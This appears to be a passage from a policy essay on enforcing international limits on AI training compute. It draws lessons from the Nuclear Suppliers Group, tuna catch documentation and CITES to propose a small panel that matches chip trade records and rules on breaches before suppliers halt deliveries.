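The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules were weak before 2008. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes how Russia exported nuclear equipment to India, and then China to Pakistan, without the inspections that the guidelines required. When China later planned to sell Pakistan two more reactors, it argued that an agreement made before it joined the group covered them, according to *Why Indians are not welcome members at the NSG club*, an opinion article in DNA. No independent panel could rule on that argument.

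### When each market makes its own list

Fishing also shows that two well-informed governments can reach very different conclusions when they judge separately. The European Union and the United States each identify countries that tolerate illegal fishing. By 2016 they had named 51 between them, and only three were on both lists. EU member states made up a quarter of the American list, but the EU had listed no European country.

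The lists had different purposes, so some of the mismatch is reasonable. But Hosch also finds the European standards unclear. The United States published detailed reasons but had not yet followed any of its findings with an import ban. A country on one list could therefore expect to keep selling to the other market. Churchill (2019) notes in *International Trade Law Aspects of Measures to combat IUU and Unsustainable Fishing* that the FAO's plan against illegal fishing advises governments to avoid unilateral trade measures.

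The tuna and wildlife cases suggest that states can be left to apply penalties themselves, even when no court can force them to act. A shared finding is more useful than a shared power to punish, because it lets every government know when to act and the target know what will end the restriction. The tuna cases probably make this look easier than it would be for chips. Hosch explains that the catch and most of the money bypassed the countries whose flags the ships flew, so those countries lost little by striking the ships off their registers. A government that wanted to build a powerful AI system would have much more to give up.

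### Slow, blocked or captured

More than 19 months passed between ICCAT's warning in 1995 and the American ban. In that time, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the assumptions used earlier. CITES has a similar backlog. In November 2023, compliance cases took up so much of its Standing Committee's week that the committee dropped about 20 other items from its agenda. Scanlon reports complaints there about unclear findings of fact and a lack of due process.

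The Nuclear Suppliers Group's consensus rule can protect a state that has broken its promises. A powerful member can also use its influence to get an exception that other members dislike, as the United States did for India.

Members can also set the limit itself to suit their own interests. In 2006 ICCAT's members set the next year's bluefin quota for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean at 29,500 tonnes, roughly twice what its scientists had advised. CITES could be suspected of bias, because all 31 trade suspensions counted in an article from IISD, a research institute, were against developing countries. Weak administrations may be a better explanation, but a chip regime with the same pattern would have trouble looking fair.

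Canada and China have argued that CITES should judge countries only against the treaty, not against resolutions members adopt later. This argument would be a serious problem for a compute limit that the parties had to lower every year as algorithms improved, because a state could claim that only the original figure bound it. The treaty would have to provide from the start that revisions are binding, as the Montreal Protocol does when its members speed up a phase-out.

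### The smallest useful body

A common body for compute limits could consist of a small secretariat and a panel of technical experts. It would count as a central body because it could find violations, but it would have no inspectors and could not order penalties.

The secretariat would compare countries' records. Suppose Taiwan records 10,000 AI chips leaving for a server maker in Malaysia, and Malaysia records 9,000 arriving in data centres. Neither record looks wrong by itself, but the missing 1,000 chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 29 days if they were H100s. The secretariat of the commission for southern bluefin tuna already looks for trades that don't match, using copies of documents that exporting and importing countries both send it. ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, gave no one the job of searching its catch documents for discrepancies, and in 2013 the copies it received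 covered only 66 per cent of the reported harvest.

Such records can change behaviour if importers require them. According to Hosch, unreported catches of Atlantic bluefin probably fell from twice the legal quota to almost nothing after Japan and other markets began enforcing catch documents. The reporting rules also need updating. The European Union's *Draft Recommendation by ICCAT amending Rec. 06-13 concerning trade measures* (2025) described ICCAT's 2006 procedure as partly obsolete and proposed simpler yearly reports on imports.

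The panel would take over judging breaches. A workable procedure might have four steps:

1. A supplier that suspects a breach stops deliveries at once and sends the panel its evidence.
2. The panel hears the accused state and decides within 30 days. If it finds no breach, deliveries resume.
3. If it finds a breach, it publishes its reasons and the steps that would end the restriction. Every supplier stops deliveries under its own law and may add further penalties.
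4. The panel checks progress every three months. Once the state has taken the steps, all suppliers resume deliveries.

A panel's finding would stand unless a large majority of members rejected it, and the accused state could not vote. This reverses the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule, which lets a single friendly member protect a violator. WTO members similarly adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them oppose it or someone appeals. The panel that makes the findings could also propose a new limit each year, which would take effect unless two-thirds of the members voted against it.

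Running such a body would be cheap. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $109 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and a levy of 0.01 per cent on revenue at that level would raise about $44 million a year. Compensating suppliers for lost sales would cost far more. Nvidia's H200 sales to China in that quarter were worth about 55 times what the levy would raise in a year. The body could record each supplier's losses, but governments would have to negotiate who pays for them.

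### No body, or a stronger one

Supplier states might prefer not to create even a limited common body. The US government opposes centralized control, and waiting for a body it would accept could delay an embargo while holdouts stockpiled chips. A register showing where the world's AI chips are would attract spies, and companies would worry about their trade secrets. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has coordinated exports since the 1970s without a secretariat, so informal cooperation can last, even if members bend the rules.

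Evidence may also be secret. An intelligence agency may know about a hidden data centre but refuse to reveal how it knows. If the panel then cleared the state for lack of proof, suppliers would face pressure to resume sales they had good reason to stop. Letting each supplier refuse sales on its own authority would reduce this danger, but the state could then no longer count on the panel's decision to end the restriction.

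The first argument for a stronger body concerns the United States, where a finding alone would not stop the chips already in data centres. Matching trade records can't show what installed chips are computing. Inspectors with permanent access could discover a forbidden run while it was under way, but the host government would still have to let them in.

How quickly the panel must decide depends on the compute ceiling. A 30-day decision could still stop a run of 10²⁷ FLOP if somebody noticed it early, because a run that size takes months even on 100,000 H100s. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could finish in days, before the panel reached a decision. A low ceiling would therefore require inspectors already on site with the authority to stop a run before the hearing.
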